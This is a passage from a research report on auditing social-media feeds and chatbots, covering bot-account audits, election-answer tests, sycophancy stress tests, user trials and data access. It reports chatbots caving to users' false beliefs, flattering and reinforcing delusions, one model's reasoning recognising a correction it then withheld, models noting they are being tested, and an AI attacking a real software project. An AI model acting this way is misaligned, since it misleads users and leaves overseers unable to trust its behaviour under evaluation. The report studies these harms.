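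The team took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The others followed recommendations, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The team then calculated:

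preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the videos a recommendation-following bot watched

A positive result means the person went further than the recommendations alone would have led them. The average was positive for all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, some bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had mostly disappeared from the sidebar but lingered on the homepage.

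This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender, at least after the changes the company made in 2019, did not push the average viewer towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about influence over years, because the people in the panel had been seeing YouTube's recommendations all along, and these may have helped form part of what the formula counts as their preference. Scripted accounts can establish what a feed offers someone with a given history, but a bot can't be persuaded, bored or upset. To learn how real people respond and how the feed affects them, researchers need experiments on users, for example with a browser extension that reorders their feeds.

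Findings about feeds also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their conclusions often held only for a short time. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that TikTok led accounts interested in war or mental health into rabbit holes of extreme content. That result is reassuring about the version tested but may not hold for later ones.

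### Chatbots' answers about news and elections

The simplest behavioural audit of a chatbot is a list of questions whose answers the researchers can check. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised 22 public broadcasters to put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. According to the EBU, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The researchers had asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do, so the figure for sources may not reflect everyday use.

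The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and the share of answers to its own questions with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. There seems to have been no third round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026, though the models tested had been superseded by then.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested newer ones for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In June 2026 they put 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones about each of ten American states to six models, in English and Spanish. That made 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, the researchers had compiled correct answers from official sources beforehand. In English, 71% of the chatbots' answers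 to these questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong in ways that could mislead a voter. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. The models coped better with leading questions built on false claims, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time in English.

Other tests of election answers produced very different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. States United, an American organisation that works to protect elections, counted how often answers mentioned the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned it 39.4% of the time and Google's AI 55.6%. These results don't contradict one another, because the testers asked different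 questions and marked the answers differently. But a regulator that told chatbot companies to report their error rate without defining it would let each company choose the most flattering definition.

Generated text has no natural baseline, but where people would otherwise have used a search engine, its results are a sensible one. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

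### Conversations with a simulated user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long chatbots hold out against a user who keeps objecting, to catch sycophancy that single questions miss. Each conversation began with a question that contained a mistake, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. If the chatbot corrected the mistake, a simulated user, instructed never to give in, objected in one sentence, choosing from 24 tactics, and kept objecting in new ways for up to 25 turns. Another model scored every reply from 4 (a firm correction) to 0 (the chatbot stated the false belief as its own view). A second set of questions rested on stereotypes instead of factual mistakes.

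| Model | False facts: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model failed to give the correct answer at the start. A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. A fixed script would also have missed many collapses. It made DeepSeek collapse within five turns in 20% of conversations, compared with 50% for the user that adapted its objections. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. The model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic.

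These percentages come from a stress test and don't describe ordinary use, in which few people argue the same point 24 times. They allow a fair comparison between models, with the reservation that Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also played the user and scored the replies.

Other researchers simulate users who are vulnerable rather than stubborn. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models by asking them to reassure a user about a premature decision and varying how distressed the user seemed. A judge that did not know how distressed the user seemed marked each answer for four kinds of encouragement and four kinds of caution, and the researchers combined these marks into a score from 0 to 100. Only Claude Opus became more cautious when the user was in distress. Changing only the user's distress isolates its effect on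 the answers, in the same way that changing only the age of a scripted account isolates the effect of age on recommendations.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, responded to conspiracy theories and delusions over 20 turns. Research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user almost once per reply. Both referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mainly near the beginning and GPT-5 increasingly as the conversation went on, a difference that would not show in an average over the whole conversation.

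Dependence is the hardest of these harms to simulate. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives the instructions for a simulated user who believes it is in a deep relationship with the chatbot. At the stage of mild distress, the user describes ignoring a friend's call to keep chatting. A test like this can show whether a chatbot welcomes that choice or suggests calling the friend back, but not whether the chatbot makes people dependent, because the simulated user is scripted to become dependent whatever the chatbot replies.

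### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's delusion in 0.15% of conversations, or about one in 670. By the same arithmetic as for an auditor's random sample of answers, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case takes:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9985) ≈ 2,000 conversations

Kirgis and colleagues had 14 conversations for each combination of chatbot version and access method. Even a failure that occurs in a fifth of such conversations would have a 4% chance of not appearing in any of the 14.

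Comparing two versions takes more. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of conversations and the new one in 3%, a rise of half. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800 conversations per version

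At 25 turns each, the two versions would have to write 190,000 replies in total. Tang and colleagues used only 100 questions of each kind because of the cost.

Repeating the same questions adds less information than asking new ones, because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Repetition is still worthwhile because a chatbot's output is partly random. If a tester ran 100 questions 38 times each, and results for the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 3,800 conversations would contain about as much information on the overall failure rate as 3,800 / (1 + 37 × 0.1), or roughly 800, independent conversations.

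Small samples also make rankings unreliable. In the election test, each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, once each. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, but the margin of error on that five-point difference is about eight points, so chance could explain it. The 28-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, at 61%, is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

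A tester can use far fewer conversations by making failure likely, as Tang and colleagues did. But the results then do not show how often the failure occurs among real users, which a regulator would need to know to judge how serious the risk is.

### Differences between the test and the product

Most researchers reach chatbots through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a model thousands of prompts. The consumer product may use a different system prompt and add filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI offered these API versions for evaluating the models in ChatGPT, but because the difference varies between models, auditors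 can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

Companies can use this difference to dismiss unwelcome findings. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent five months in 2026 asking chatbots through APIs about claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors. OpenAI replied that the charity had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the charity had used outdated models and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Both objections are reasonable, but Google ran its own check after Full Fact contacted it. By then the charity had published articles debunking the claims, and some chatbots had corrected themselves by citing those articles.

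A company can also change a model without announcing it. Sam Paech, one of Kirgis's co-authors, tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When the whole team used the same prompts and the same API model in October, they found roughly the reverse. Daily testing makes such changes easier to spot, because a lasting shift from a particular date suggests an update, while one odd answer may be chance. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

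Memory is harder to reproduce. The election test used no earlier conversations, and Kirgis and colleagues chose temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. Both decisions make the results easier to compare but exclude users who have confided in ChatGPT for six months. A tester could create such a history by sending messages every day for six months, but it would represent only one invented person, and OpenAI might replace the model before the test ended.

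Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people doing the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they seldom showed realistic frustration, so the chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap on coding and writing tasks, although combining simulators with different habits narrowed it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends comparing whole sets of conversations, because simulated conversations may each look plausible but together lack the variety of real ones.

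These studies mostly concern practical tasks. The error may not run in the same direction in tests of companionship or delusion, because testers write those simulated users to be difficult. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept typing from an ambulance and then from hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it.

Large tests also need a model to judge the replies, because people can't read 190,000 of them. In SPINE, the judge agreed with a human on 88% of a sample of 100 replies. This agreement is good enough to distinguish a collapse rate of 20% from one of 62%, but not to measure rare failures. If 15 conversations in 10,000 contain a failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 100 false alarms. A person would have to check every flagged conversation. People also disagree with each other. The correlation between Kirgis and colleagues'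 two human graders was only 0.41 across the individual behaviours.

Some models also produce text saying that they are being tested. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often produced text calling it a test. The drop in attacks may hold outside tests, or part of it may disappear. This problem is milder in audits of feeds, because a platform that detects a bot may block it, which the researcher will notice, whereas a model that detects a test keeps answering. SPINE's simulated user would not be hard to detect, because it never stops objecting.

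### Legal risks for testers

Terms of service often forbid fake accounts and automated use, and a TikTok audit needs both. To be useful to researchers, bots have to pass as real users, but this disguise makes them look like the spam operations that platforms try to keep out. A chatbot tester who sends hundreds of messages about delusions or self-harm may trigger the company's safety systems and lose the account halfway through the study.

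American law offers some protection. Researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination brought *Sandvig v. Barr*, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the main US computer crime law. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the threat alone may deter a small research group.

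In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more for long conversations, because a suspension destroys the history the tester has built up. The American attorneys general who wrote to chatbot companies in December 2025 wanted similar protection from retaliation. Under a voluntary promise, the company would still decide what counts as good faith, so a regulator or another independent body would be better placed to approve testers.

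### From behaviour to the optimization target

These tests work well for recording the behaviour of both feeds and chatbots. A research group can run the same conversations on each new chatbot release for a modest sum, and others can repeat its work. The tests are much weaker evidence of what a company has optimized its system to do. Unwanted topics returned in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts, which could mean that the feed ranks watch time above what users say they want, or simply that it gives little weight to old signals.

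Chatbot behavior has even more possible explanations. A model might give in to a persistent user because the company rewarded thumbs-up ratings, because the company's raters preferred agreeable answers, or because managers chose the version that brought people back. An outside tester could have counted the unprompted goodbyes from the chatbot Meta trained on heart reactions, but would hardly have guessed that this training caused them.

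Tang and colleagues come closer to the cause by examining the reasoning that some models write before they reply. That reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and type of question, so ignorance can't explain those cases. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to correct them, but the reply left the correction out. The team also suggests that models defend facts less firmly than they reject stereotypes because training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches them to stand by a fact under pressure. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by training a model, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Tests with access to a model's internals could examine the explanation more directly.

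Behavioural tests can still help a regulator decide where to look. If someone had run the same few hundred conversations through ChatGPT every day in April 2025, the rate of agreement would probably have jumped when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. That would have given a regulator good reason to ask OpenAI which rewards it had just changed, even though the test would not have identified the thumbs-up signal.

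## Experiments and data from real users

To measure how feeds and chatbots affect people, researchers have to study real users instead of scripted accounts. The most reliable way is to randomly assign users to different versions of a system, because users who pick their own version may have differed from the start.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

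The tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm also picked more tweets that attacked political opponents, and participants said they felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets it picked.

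The team also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Participants very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own A/B tests, which had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. At least for politics, then, optimizing for engagement did not give people what they said they wanted.

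An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. The team simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person liked best out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The result might not hold in a real feed, which has far more than 20 tweets to choose from. Still, it is a warning for chatbot companies that hope to fix sycophancy by asking users for considered opinions, since people may sincerely want a chatbot that takes their side.

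### Changing a feed without the platform's help

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that went further by altering what people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed an extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension then reordered the feed, which took about three seconds. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* likens the extension to an ad blocker.

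The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The team equates each shift with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that extend almost to zero, but both are in the expected directions. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

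The effect on engagement is less clear. The preprint reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The study later appeared in *Science*, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Even if so, X would lose little engagement, which weakens the argument that a platform would lose too much by showing less hostility.

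The experiment measured the effect of a kind of post, not the effect of X's optimization target. The researchers chose which posts to move, so their results would be the same whether X had promoted hostility deliberately, by accident or not at all.

### Why switching an algorithm off is not enough

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's unmodified algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The team randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

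| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are in standard deviations. The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of whom people followed. The algorithm promoted political activists, and people new to it began to follow conservative ones. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have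 differed in ways the researchers could not measure, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry.

The same problem could arise with a chatbot. If a company makes its chatbot less flattering and users' habits stay the same, the flattery may still have helped form those habits. A trial that starts with existing users could miss this.

### The Meta studies and the emergency changes

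The best-known feed experiments found almost no political effects. Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that those users saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, companion studies that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also left attitudes unchanged.

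In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a problem with the comparison. Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. Courthouse News reports 63 of these "break glass" changes, starting in early November 2020. The changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so for part of the study the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. A reader could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm also protected people from misinformation. *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Slashdot in *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

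Random assignment still made the study a fair test of the ranking that Facebook was using at the time. The criticism also concerns what people saw, and does not show that the normal algorithm would have changed their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest instead that the null result arose because Meta's users had already spent years with the algorithm before the researchers switched it off.

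Both explanations could be partly right. The emergency changes show that randomization cannot protect a study if the company alters one of the versions being compared. OpenAI could easily update the model or its system prompt during a month-long trial of ChatGPT, so researchers would need a dated record of every change or a version that OpenAI agreed to freeze.

### Why reordering does not work for a chatbot

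Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built their extension for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* because otherwise only platforms could test feed ranking. Posts reach the user's device as separate items, so the extension can reorder them without knowing how the platform scored them. The unaltered feed serves as the baseline.

An extension for ChatGPT could intercept a reply and have another model rewrite it without flattery. But the user would be reading the other model's text. The conversation would also stop making sense after a few turns, because ChatGPT would still have its original reply in the history while the user responded to the edited one.

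A cleverer extension might request five replies from ChatGPT and show the least flattering. This comes closer to reordering a feed, and it could reveal how people react to a less agreeable chatbot. However, all five replies would come from the same model, and if its training had made them all too flattering, the extension would have no better reply to show.

### Month-long trials of chatbots

Trials on people transfer to chatbots much better. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They used system prompts to set the manner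 of each voice.

People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. But the voice itself affected how long people talked, so the adjusted result leaves out any harm that the engaging voice caused by keeping them talking.

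People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more.

On average, participants' loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time they spent with other people. Fang and colleagues say they cannot attribute either change to ChatGPT, because they had no group without a chatbot and the season or holidays might explain both. The trial could compare ways of using ChatGPT but could not show whether using it was better than not using it.

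For a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million real conversations. They used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or dependence, and kept only the resulting labels, so nobody read the conversations. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

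The team also received 4,076 survey replies and could link them to the respondents' accounts, which normally only a company can do. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode had at first been available only on phones. Some of the people the researchers most wanted to hear from may never have seen it.

### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

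Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial without needing a chatbot company's cooperation. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the model friendlier, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers could vary the vector's strength, as a drug trial varies the dose.

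They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks, and each participant had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier chats and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in the future. After a month, the warm versions had produced no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

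This trial is the most useful so far for judging optimization targets. Companies often train chatbots on ratings of single answers or short conversations, which are collected when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. A target based on return visits might be worse, since it would also reward attachment.

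About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The estimate is rough, and because it compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, it is little help in predicting how much harm a company would prevent by making its chatbot slightly less friendly.

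Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people liked the warmest version less. The team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become warmer over that period, with the typical 2025 model fairly close to the peak. A company that tested increasingly warm versions for engagement could therefore settle near the level that produces the most attachment without intending to.

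### What agreement does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that studied sycophancy more directly, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the critics. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had made some of the chatbots about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and others not sycophantic.

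In the live chats, the sycophantic version made people about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither telling people that the reply came from an AI nor making its tone less human made a significant difference, so a warning label or a more formal style would probably not solve the problem.

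Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone rating the chat afterwards might not notice the omission, in which case a reward based on such ratings would not correct it.

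These experiments provide good evidence that a short conversation can shift someone's judgement. They don't show whether people later failed to apologize, because the researchers measured only intentions. For the imagined disputes, the researchers compared flattering replies with replies that sided against the user, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more humble rather than flattery making them more stubborn. A third group that received no advice would help separate these effects.

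The team also compared the chatbots with people. On requests for advice and similar questions, 11 models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than human respondents did. When users of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. Human advice is a sensible comparison for everyday conflicts, although the majority on a Reddit forum can be wrong.

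### Conversations that users donate

Trials usually exclude the most serious cases, because researchers cannot ethically expose someone to a chatbot to try to induce a delusion. But some users have already developed delusions while talking to a chatbot, and they can download their chat history and give it to researchers. Donated conversations include months of memory, long silences and the user's real circumstances, all of which simulated users lack. Researchers can see whether the chatbot introduced a strange belief or merely accepted it, and what it wrote when the user began to have doubts.

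Donations cannot establish how common such cases are. Suppose one user in 1,000 has had conversations that fed a delusion, and that these users are 50 times as likely as others to donate. They would then make up about 5% of donors, and a researcher who treated donors as representative would overestimate the problem almost fiftyfold. Donations could also lead to an underestimate. People who still believe the delusion may see nothing wrong with the chats, while others may be too ill or ashamed to donate. Donors may also delete the conversations that embarrass them most.

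Comparing a donor's conversations before and after an update avoids part of this problem, because each person serves as their own baseline. If 2,000 people donated their full histories for the first half of 2025, researchers could check whether ChatGPT agreed with them more often in the days after the GPT-4o update of 24 April. They could reasonably start with the classifier prompts that Phang and colleagues published. The comparison would work best if researchers recruited donors for a reason unrelated to the update, because people who volunteered after a bad experience that week would make the change look larger than it was.

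Donors also share information about people who did not consent. A conversation about a marriage may contain a spouse's diagnosis, a child's name and one side of a quarrel. A conversation with someone who has delusions may include accusations against a neighbour. Cheng and colleagues limited this risk by steering participants towards low-stakes conflicts, but someone donating old conversations has no such guidance. Removing names gives little protection when other details identify a person, as in "my sister, the only vet in the village".

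One solution is to run the classifiers on the donor's own computer and send researchers only the labels, much as OpenAI kept only labels from its logs. This would protect third parties fairly well. But the researchers could not check the labels against the text, and classifiers are likely to mislabel unusual conversations, which are often the important ones. A better compromise might be to use labels for most donors and read full transcripts from a few, in a secure setting, with third parties' details removed by hand.

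### Choosing a baseline for a chatbot

These results all depend on what the researchers compared the chatbot with. ChatGPT has no chronological mode to serve as a baseline, so an overseer has to choose among several imperfect alternatives.

| Compare ChatGPT with | What a difference would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | The combined effect of everything OpenAI changed | Which change was responsible, and whether the earlier version was already too flattering |
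| The same version with memory off | What stored information adds | The effect of post-training, which both versions share |
| A version trained without user-approval signals | What those signals contribute | The effect of other rewards and of how OpenAI chose the release |
| Another company's chatbot | Which product has better or worse effects | Why, since the two differ in almost everything |
| No chatbot | The overall effect of having access to ChatGPT | Which feature caused it |

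Switching memory off is the easiest option, but it may reveal the least about flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, yet memory had no effect on most outcomes. Even people whose chatbot had no memory rated the warm versions as more personalized. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to have much effect, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on someone who has confided in ChatGPT for a year.

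The best way to test how an optimization target affects a chatbot is to compare it with a version trained without the suspected signal. Meta's researchers made a similar comparison when they trained versions of Meta AI with different weights on heart reactions. A version trained without the signal is the nearest equivalent to a chronological feed, but it isn't an exact one. A chronological feed ignores predicted engagement altogether, whereas a chatbot trained without thumbs-up rewards would still have learned from raters who may like agreeable answers.

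Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT, but they can use a steering vector on an open model to imitate the suspected effect of its training. If making Llama warmer increases users' attachment to it, that is a good reason to worry about a similarly warm ChatGPT, though it is not evidence that OpenAI's rewards made ChatGPT warm.

To find out whether chatbots do more good than harm, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use them. Trials of social media have included such a group. In one cited by Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. A similar trial of ChatGPT would have to track what people did instead of using it, because someone who loses access may open Gemini, call a friend or do neither. Taking ChatGPT away from existing users might also understate its effects, as happened when people switched off X's algorithm. Researchers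 could instead give ChatGPT to randomly chosen people who have never used it, but more than a billion people already use chatbots, and those who don't may be unusual.

### What a company's own A/B tests could add

A chatbot company can already make the comparisons that outsiders find hardest. It has the earlier version, the new version and any candidates it rejected, and it can randomly assign users to them during everyday use. Those users don't have to install anything, keep to set topics or be paid to chat.

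It also has enough users to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of finding a change of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, a trial needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people per group

Each group would be about three times as large as Kirk and colleagues' month-long sample. Detecting rare harms takes many more people. To detect an update that raised the share of users with a serious problem from 0.15% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 110,000 people per group. No academic team is likely to recruit that many, but a trial of that size would be small for ChatGPT.

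A large experiment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good because people liked the model. To learn how the update affected them as well, OpenAI could have run Phang and colleagues' classifiers on both groups' conversations and asked a random sample of each group about loneliness, dependence and time spent with friends.

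Most A/B tests are probably also too short. Meta compared versions of its social chatbots for a week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of the warm versions' early appeal had gone by the fourth week, and the sadness people felt when conversations ended rose mainly in that last week, as they were about to lose daily access. A one-week test would have favoured the warm versions and missed most of that rise. Companies could keep a small random group on the previous version for several months after each launch and compare that group with everyone else.

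Outsiders normally see none of these tests, and a company that publishes only the favourable ones could seriously mislead them. An overseer with legal access should therefore ask for the results of every test that informed a launch decision, including measures the company collected but did not use.

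## Researchers' access to company data

A chatbot company's A/B tests, launch records and conversation logs contain evidence that outsiders cannot recreate. The DSA gives researchers a right to request some of this evidence, and Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes the DSA as the only law that compels platforms to share data in this way. Researchers have used the law to obtain public posts from social media companies, often after long disputes. By mid-September 2026, none had obtained internal data, which a study of ChatGPT would need most.

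### Before the law

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, to share the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, ended a similar study of Instagram's feed that summer after what it considered a threat from Facebook. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) mentions the episode when explaining why researchers who collect data themselves fear legal action.

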